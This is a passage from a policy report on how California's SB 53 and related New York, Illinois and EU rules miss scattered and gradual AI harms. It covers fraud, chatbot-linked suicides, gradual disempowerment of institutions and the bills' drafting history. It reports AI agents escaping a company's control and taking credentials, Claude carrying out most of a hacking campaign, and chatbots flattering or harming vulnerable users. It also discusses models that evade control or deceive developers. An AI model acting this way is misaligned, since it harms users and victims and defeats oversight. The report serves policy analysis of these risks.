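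The AI figure could be much too low, since many victims don't report the fraud or never learn that a voice was synthetic. It could also overstate AI's contribution, because some of these criminals would have succeeded without it, and few victims know whether the tool was a frontier model. A whole year of reported AI fraud in the United States falls just short of the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from one incident. In one of the best-known cases, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million, a fortieth of that threshold, in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

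The harm from cyberattacks is harder to add up because victims rarely know what tools an attacker used. Anthropic has described two campaigns that used its model Claude. In August 2025 it reported that one criminal had stolen data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms sometimes exceeding $500,000. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while humans made a handful of key decisions. Neither campaign came near the harm threshold, and the human involvement might have kept both outside the definition anyway.

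### People in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said an updated model gave undesirable answers in sensitive conversations 65–80% less often. In August, it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

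OpenAI made that acknowledgement on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, faced similar suits from families and agreed to settle several in January 2026.

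OpenAI's figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why the number harmed is hard to find. Each reply may look acceptable when a reviewer reads it alone, even if months of reassurance are narrowing the user's view of their life. If a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may be a cause, a response to the isolation, or both. Averages can hide harm to one group when others benefit, and some studies find that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. Li and colleagues therefore want long-term studies of users, and warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful.

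About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. At the global average rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year, and nobody could detect the change by examining individual cases.

### Laws that already apply

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and remind them to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. New York has had a similar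 law since November 2025, which its attorney general enforces. Both laws cover chatbots that keep up something like a personal relationship, so a company might argue that neither covers a general assistant.

Product liability may cover the rest. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI go ahead and treated its app as a product for her design claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If the police can find the people responsible for fraud and hacking, criminal law punishes them.

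In AGORA's text of SB 53, two of the reporting triggers, loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, can apply to a single death. Neither fits these cases well, because nobody has broken into the weights, and a chatbot that follows its training and gives a vulnerable user a harmful answer is hard to describe as out of control. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it is not among the crimes the act lists.

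The EU's reporting duty, which also starts at a single death, fits these cases better, though the provider still has to learn of the death and connect it to the model.

These laws make the omission from SB 53 less serious. But they mostly address harm to one victim at a time or regulate one kind of product, and none requires a frontier developer to estimate the total harm its model causes.

### Drugs, cars and platforms

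Other industries have long had to add up scattered harms. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, even without proof that the drug caused them. Analysts then look for patterns by comparing reports across drugs. If 3% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for all other drugs, the ratio is 3. One common screening rule flags a ratio of at least 2 if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

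A similar database could show that one model appears unusually often in reports of self-harm. But this method works best for rare injuries, and much less well when a product slightly increases the rate of a common one. The painkiller Vioxx may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, according to a team led by an FDA scientist. Heart disease is so common that individual reports could not establish whether the drug was responsible, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial. Reports of suicide would be similarly hard to interpret. News coverage of a lawsuit would also prompt more reports about the company being sued, even if its model was no more harmful than others.

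US car safety law applies to defects, even if nobody has crashed. A manufacturer must tell the regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and must then fix it free of charge. In some General Motors cars, a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. GM employees knew of problems for about a decade before the company recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014. GM's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, spread over many separate crashes. A law that covered only single incidents with more than 50 victims would not have applied to any of those crashes.

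Frontier models suit this approach in one respect, because a developer can fix a hosted model for all its users at once. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defect in a product that gives some wrong answers even when it works normally. A repeatable failure, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, seems a good candidate.

Defect reporting would also address harm that the developer never sees. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that a company may see its model helping with a weapon but not what happens next. The paper recommends escalating before any confirmed harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Those conditions fit weapons better than chatbots, but applying them would at least stop a company from waiting until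 people have died.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can examine patterns without first finding an injury or a defect. Once designated, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, minors, and physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay might harm its users. The finding did not require any single video to be dangerous. However, it came two years after the Commission opened the case, and the process still begins with each company writing its own assessment.

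This method suits chatbots well, since they also affect people through repeated use. It may already cover ChatGPT's search feature, which OpenAI reported in 2025 had about 120 million monthly users in the EU. Unlike defect reporting, though, it doesn't clearly specify when a company must act.

### Why set the threshold so high?

With a high threshold, developers know which harms to look for. Goodwin describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation or privacy. If a frontier statute covered every serious harm, a company's safety staff might spend most of their time on common complaints and too little on a model that can help build a biological weapon. Victims of ordinary harms can also sue for compensation, but after a pandemic there might be nobody able to pay the damages.

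False alarms are another good reason for a threshold. If OpenAI had to report, each week, every user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, it would send California more than 60 million reports a year. An emergency office could not read that many, and many people would stop confiding in a chatbot that reported them to the state.

Some accumulating harm also comes from abilities that almost everyone wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of AI replacing workers. That risk comes from the model being useful, so a developer can't easily remove it by changing the model, and society has to manage much of it after release.

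Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the standard in the present definition difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous, and predicts that companies will exploit this against employees who speak up. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition relatively broad in that employees need not show a clear violation of the law, but says it covers only certain kinds of harm above a high threshold.

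The arguments for a high threshold are convincing, but they justify the large numbers much better than the requirement that the harm come from a "single incident". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, which is roughly the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, minus the harm that would happen without AI. On that measure, many medium-sized attacks can matter as much as one large attack, while rare and trivial harms would still fall below the threshold. The estimates would be uncertain, and a company could choose assumptions that favor it.

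A simpler change would keep the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but add up all the harm from the same defect. The law would need to count harm over a long enough period. The deaths from GM's ignition switch were spread over about a decade, so yearly totals might still have fallen below the threshold.

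## Gradual handover of decisions without an incident

People could lose control of their society without any incident if companies and governments keep handing decisions to AI because each handover saves money or gives better results. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment and argue that the loss could become permanent even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

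### Why institutions need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add the less obvious reason that institutions have never been able to function without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. People can put pressure on an institution that needs them by refusing to cooperate. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit summarises the conclusion that these systems will probably serve human interests less well once human thinking stops being useful to them.

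AI labor that is cheaper than human labor would push down wages, so households would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what households want. AI systems would also produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship in people's lives. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out, but this tendency weakens once nobody depends on those people's work. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages loses little when its citizens strike, and it can use AI to replace officials and police officers who might refuse an order.

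Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, AI-written media can make reliance on AI seem normal, and a government that depends on revenue from AI will hesitate to restrict it.

The argument depends on four premises:

- institutions serve people largely because they need them;
- AI will replace people in nearly all of their work;
- competition will push even worried companies and governments to go along;
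- votes and property rights won't protect people once institutions no longer need them.

The first premise has some historical support, since governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable than governments funded by taxes. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxes. Critics have mostly attacked the last premise.

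### Owners, voters and honest assistants

Tom Davidson, who has also warned about AI-enabled coups, disputes this scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people would still own the companies and machines, so they would receive the income even if wages disappeared, and governments could tax and redistribute it. People with money would also still decide which culture sells. And if AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what their users want, they would warn anyone about to lose power. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose control against their will.

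He accepts that most people might lose influence to a small group of owners and officials. But he guesses that, with alignment solved, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can keep formal power but lose actual control. The British tax office descends from medieval customs collectors whose revenue the king could spend. It still works in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it does. An AI system that works for an institution would probably serve the institution rather than the person who nominally heads it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was beheaded and another overthrown. This is a good objection because it suggests powerful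 people notice when they are losing control and fight back.

Ownership may also protect people less than wages do. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to replace them with. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Another co-author of the paper thinks people might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterward.

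Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, honest assistants sell badly, and warnings sound like personal attacks. He found the case more convincing than he expected, but still thought the outcome unlikely.

His criticism applies better to owners and heads of government than to everyone else, because most people own little capital and have only one vote. The frontier statutes have the same problem with both versions of the process, since both can happen without an incident.

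### Could people take the decisions back?

A slow process also leaves time to respond, and Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it starts. Jedlička expects people to resist such trends. He borrows a metaphor from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it, and thinks the spread of AI could therefore change direction or even reverse.

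*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it to AI. People who no longer make decisions lose the ability to make them well, and eventually they can't challenge the systems that replaced them, although they still vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to both losses.

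Australia's "Robodebt" scheme gives the optimists some support. From 2015, the welfare agency used a simple automated method to calculate supposed debts from people's average income. The government abandoned the method in 2019 after a legal challenge, and in 2020 it promised to refund 721 million Australian dollars. But abandoning the method took four years, and by then hundreds of thousands of people had received unlawful demands. The victims also had an obvious reason to complain, whereas people would have much less reason to reverse a system that worked well, even as officials forgot how to do without it.

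### What people delegate now

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to reflect their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

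Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

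Users rated these conversations higher than average, which weakens Davidson's hope that people will insist on honest assistants. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

The study mostly measures potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't track a user who relies on Claude a little more each month. Deferring to an AI can also be sensible, as following a doctor's advice often is. Above all, the study is about individuals, while the theory of gradual disempowerment is mainly about institutions.

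There is less data on institutions. AI companies have delegated a great deal of their coding and research to AI, but they are unusual. In December 2024, US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as a year earlier. Each use counts equally, whether the tool drafts emails or screens claims, and the list doesn't show how often staff overrule the software.

In a clearer example, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud without human review between 2013 and 2015. The state later checked about 22,000 of those decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Neither Michigan nor Australia used a frontier model, so these cases show only that governments will delegate important decisions, sometimes to very bad systems.

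### Handing over decisions on purpose

People may also give up decisions deliberately. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

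Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but distinguished this from letting it do particular tasks. He said it is clearly desirable in some cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which republished an Axios report. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs.

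None of the three executives argued for letting AI govern, but others openly defend handing over control. Davidson writes that keeping control from aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If enough voters and officials agreed with him, they could hand over control entirely through lawful decisions.

Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a slow handover. Governing consists largely of tasks, and an agency can automate them one at a time without deciding to let AI govern.

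### Ten years at a housing agency

Suppose a state agency in the US gives out rent subsidies. It can fund 5,000 new households a year, and 20,000 apply. In 2027 it buys a system built on a large frontier developer's model.

| Year | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Summarises applications | Choose the households |
| 2029 | Ranks the applicants | Approve the ranking, with occasional changes |
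| 2031 | Decides routine cases | Handle appeals and unusual cases, with half the staff |
| 2033 | Also drafts the rules on who gets priority | Sign the rules |
| 2035 | Also decides appeals and writes the agency's reports | Read summaries of the reports |
| 2037 | Runs the whole scheme | Keep every legal power over it |

The system makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, complaints fall, and no household loses a subsidy it already had. In 2037 the legislature considers giving priority to families with young children. The model predicts that this would double waiting times. Nobody left at the agency can check the prediction or run the scheme by hand, so the legislators drop the idea.

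This scenario meets almost no part of the state definition of catastrophic risk. Nobody has been injured, and the applicants who missed out never had the subsidy, so they have not lost property in any ordinary sense. Even if a court counted a wrongful refusal as lost property, each loss would be small and separate. The model has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or committed a crime. It has not evaded anyone's control either, because it followed every instruction and the agency could switch it off at any time if it were willing to stop processing applications.

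No stage produces a critical safety incident either, because none involves injury, theft of the model's weights or deception. Only the developer has duties under SB 53, and it could comply for all ten years without mentioning the handover. It would have to consider the agency's dependence only if it expected that dependence to lead to something that meets the definition, such as a model that refuses to be switched off and causes mass casualties.

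One housing agency is not a catastrophe, but the fear is that thousands of agencies, courts, banks and schools will go through similar stages. Adding up harm across incidents would help with fraud or medical errors, but not here, because the casualties and property damage would still total zero. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event behind it, so a law about single incidents fits it very poorly.

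### Society as a whole

The EU's rules seem more likely to cover a gradual handover, since they don't require an incident and they mention both "society as a whole" and democratic processes. Legislators who can't change a housing policy have arguably lost some democratic control.

A provider could reply that the agency chose to cut its staff, that many companies' models contribute to the wider trend, and that applicants got better decisions than before. The first reply is easier to answer than the others, since the agency could cut its staff only because the model was so capable. Even a provider that took the risk seriously could do little about its customers' staffing.

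The Code's category of loss of control fits less well, because it concerns whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the agency still can. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the phrase means, and focuses on whether people control the things they care about, which may not require direct control of AI. The legislature has lost control of housing policy in that sense, although nobody has lost control in the Code's sense. An official could argue that the agency no longer "reliably" directs a model it can't check, but this stretches the word.

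The category of risks to society as a whole is therefore more likely to cover gradual disempowerment than the loss-of-control category is, provided the developer accepts that the risk is systemic. Even then, the reporting rules would apply only if the agency's system caused a serious incident, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law.

### Laws that require a human

Other laws deal with delegation more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the last exemption, a government can pass a law that lets its own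 agencies automate such decisions.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A March 2026 compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

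Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, so a European version of the housing system would probably count. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to make the decision.

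It also doesn't apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Digital Omnibus delayed the sections of the Act that contain it. For systems of this kind, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market on the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European agency that bought a system in mid-2027 could therefore use it to rank applicants before Article 14 applied to the system.

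California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is stricter but much narrower. A health insurer may use AI to review claims, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI tool must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

### When review becomes a formality

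A doctor can sign a decision that a computer system made. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

Reviewers often have too little time. If one official at the housing agency has to approve 400 of the model's rankings in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She may also trust the model too much. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people an automated aid that failed to mention certain events. People with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for people who relied on the instruments alone.

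Users' trust in a system can grow after it has passed its safety tests. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops questioning that advice. A test at launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but that result depends on how carefully the user checks the answers, and the user may check them less carefully a year later.

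Reviewers also have reasons to agree with a model even when they suspect it is wrong. An official who overrules it usually has to explain why and takes the blame for any mistake, while one who agrees can blame the software. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that even when a reviewer correctly identifies a mistake, the institution may fail to act on it because it fears liability or responds slowly.

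European authorities have tried to close this loophole. Under their guidance on Article 22, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that produces credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a European housing agency might breach Article 22 as early as 2029 if its officials nearly always followed the model's ranking and no law authorised the practice.

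A legislature could also require evidence that the review works. The agency could slip applications with known mistakes into the queue and publish how many its reviewers caught. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He proposed requiring agencies to show that the oversight works before they use an algorithm.

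Kulveit and colleagues describe oversight requirements as mostly "stopgaps". Careful review does not reduce the pressure to automate, and a state competing with less careful rivals may eventually repeal the requirement. Article 22 and the Californian act also apply only to decisions about particular people, so neither would prevent a housing agency from letting a model write its rules, as happened in 2033, even if the director signed the rules without reading them.

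## What the drafting record shows

Most of the scenarios that the state laws do not cover are excluded by a few phrases, such as "a single incident" and the short list of crimes. Earlier drafts contained broader versions of several of these phrases, which lawmakers later dropped. California's legislature passed a much broader bill in 2024, and SB 53 was broader in July 2025 than when it passed that September.

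### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 before he wrote SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", be able to shut their models down, and hire an auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of critical harm:

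- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
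- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

This definition would have reached several cases that SB 53 misses, including the hacker who steers a model through an attack on a power grid. It might also cover the faulty update that gives 60 patients the wrong dose, because involuntary manslaughter can rest on gross negligence. It does not require the harm to come from a single incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill had said in June 2024 that attacks on infrastructure could count "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents".

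The fourth category might have covered a bloodless takeover, if a court agreed that losing control of a government is as grave as mass casualties. The bill also restricted a developer's own use of a dangerous model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it would have applied to a chief executive who used one to plan a takeover. But the fourth category was vague, and because the bill gave no examples, a developer could fairly have asked which harms it had to test for.

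Developers would also have had to report an incident that hurt nobody if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, such as a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

Even this bill would not have covered the housing agency that slowly hands its decisions to a model, because nobody's safety or security suffers. The bill already had exclusions for publicly accessible information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and a clause giving federal contracts precedence, so these did not originate with SB 53's opponents.

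### What the veto objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

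Newsom did not object to SB 1047's definition of critical harm. His complaint about critical decisions would, if anything, favour a law with more focus on hospitals and benefits agencies. He also expressly disagreed with people who said that California had no role in national security. The veto therefore doesn't explain why SB 53 has no category for other grave harms, or why it excludes lawful federal activity.

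The drafting record lends some support to the view that other laws should handle the missing harms. Newsom wrote that the legislature had sent him separate bills on threats to democracy, misinformation, privacy, critical infrastructure and disruption of the workforce. SB 53's drafters may have left those subjects out because they assumed someone else was dealing with them.

### The working group's three risks

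After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. They answered in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). SB 53's supporters relied especially on a passage that mentions growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". SB 53's findings include the same three dangers, and the conduct the law lists follows them closely.

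The experts also recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, the risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. A spring 2024 version of SB 1047 had already used this idea, covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used marginal risk to justify the list of conduct in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing. It argued that each item had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. Monoculture and the slow handover of decisions both do badly on this test, because hospitals already depended on shared software before they had AI, and governments were already delegating decisions to much simpler programs. The test may help explain why both are missing, but nobody in the committee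 gave that as the reason.

The committee's staff knew about some of the missing risks. Their July analysis borrows the categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. Under systemic risks, it warns that widespread use of a few models could expose healthcare and finance to "systemic failures". It also quotes the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks on people who control powerful systems using them to "suppress dissent". The September analysis repeats both passages. Legislators had a short description of monoculture and of abuse by insiders each time the committee voted, but the definition focuses on malicious use and loss of control.

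Lack of evidence does not explain this well. The July analysis counts workforce displacement and unreliable models among harms that have already happened, but describes loss of control and large-scale malicious harm as "less-established".

### SB 53 between July and September

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
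| Number of events | No single-incident rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including precise instructions to a human | Conducting or assisting in any attack | Any attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
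| Human role in those crimes | Limited oversight | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight |
| Other grave harms | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The most important deletion is probably "scheme, or course of conduct". A hundred attacks planned by one gang are a scheme, and a year of the same fraud by one model is arguably a course of conduct. Both would have counted under the July draft if the total harm was large enough, though attacks by a hundred unrelated criminals would still have been hard to fit under that wording.

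When the legislature removes a provision from a bill before passing it, California courts treat the removal as strong evidence against reading the provision back into the act. The deletion therefore weakens the argument that a coordinated campaign is one "incident", even with the act's instruction to construe it liberally. The committee's analyses also help resolve the ambiguity left by the missing comma. Both analyses set out the casualties and the property damage and then say that "such harm" must arise from a single incident, so the committee evidently thought that the limit applied to both kinds of harm.

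Arson and kidnapping dropped out of the definition in the same way. California classes both as serious felonies, so the early July text covered them without naming them. Another edit removed damage to "rights in money", which would have helped cover the scenario where a faulty update costs airlines and banks $5 billion. The committee added intangible property at the same time, so the effect of that removal is less clear.

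Reporting duties narrowed even more, and none of the following provisions survived unchanged. In July, a developer would have had to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights or modification of them, whether or not anyone was hurt. An engineer caught secretly editing a model to favour himself would have been reportable. So would loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The committee also added a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

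If the committee's July wording had become law, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. Agents that had escaped the company's control took credentials and private code, and that wording counted loss of intangible property.

The harm condition is also hard to reconcile with the experts' advice. The July analysis quotes a passage in which they praised reporting systems that collect "near misses" in other industries.

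### Who asked for the changes

The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives one reason, "to address opposition concerns", for a long list of changes. The list includes the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost equity, the harm condition on incident reports, and the removal of independent audits, which the July amendments would have started in 2030.

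The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had asked for several of these in a letter that the July analysis reproduces. They called it contradictory to cover both a single incident and a "scheme or course of conduct", and said this vastly expanded the bill. They objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention", because ordinary software can already help with an attack. They also wanted to exclude public data, immaterial contributions and "federation operation" (presumably federal operations). By September they had most of what they wanted. The groups had also objected to calling contractors "employees" in the whistleblower provisions and suggested protecting them under another term, but the September version left contractors out altogether.

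The groups did not get everything they wanted. In their letter, they also asked to exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the act still covers all three when the model acts without meaningful oversight. Companies did not get the 60 days they wanted to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The groups had also complained that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies, but the final act excludes more companies because its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.

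The record does not make clear who sought two of the changes. The exclusion for lost equity is not among the requests in the July letter, though the September analysis lists it with the other concessions. The committee itself lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 in July. The analysis explains most of the committee's other amendments at length but gives no reason for this one. Lowering the threshold made the law broader, so industry is unlikely to have requested it.

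The trade groups do not appear to have been the only influence on the final definition. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Those negotiations were private. Newsom may have insisted on some of the deletions that match the letter as a condition of signing.

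### New York and Illinois

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no single-incident rule either. It covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a mass-casualty weapon or by a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. As in SB 1047, the crime could be any that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they had to report some incidents that hurt nobody.

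The March 2026 amendment replaced all this with California's approach. It widened the law in some ways, by lowering the casualty threshold and making evasion of control a separate kind of conduct. But it also removed New York's longer list of crimes and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and added the single-incident rule and the exclusions. Governor Hochul objected that the obligations were not specific enough, and she presented the agreement as a common standard with California. Neither stated reason concerns whether a particular scenario is dangerous.

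Illinois lawmakers were willing to go beyond California, since they required the yearly audit that California had dropped, but they copied its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Copying is defensible because it lets a company write one risk assessment for California, New York and Illinois. It also means that concessions made in Sacramento over a few weeks in the summer of 2025 now limit the law in the other two states, where the same opponents did not have to win them again.

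### Europe's two lists

The EU's experts published three drafts of the Code of Practice before the final text of July 2025. The first, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the first four were compulsory, as they are now. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for possible consideration, and automated AI research was no longer listed as a separate risk.

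Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made assessing risks to democracy and fundamental rights voluntary. The final text partly reversed the change by requiring providers to consider such risks, but it doesn't require them to treat any as systemic.

For most of the scenarios in this report, the drafters considered compulsory treatment of a wider set of risks but settled on a duty to think about them. A longer compulsory list would have been expensive, particularly if the number of covered models grows as fast as the chairs warned it might.

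The drafters also had less freedom than a legislature. A code can explain how to comply with the Act, but it can't change the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Parliament and the member states chose. That definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### What silence can't prove

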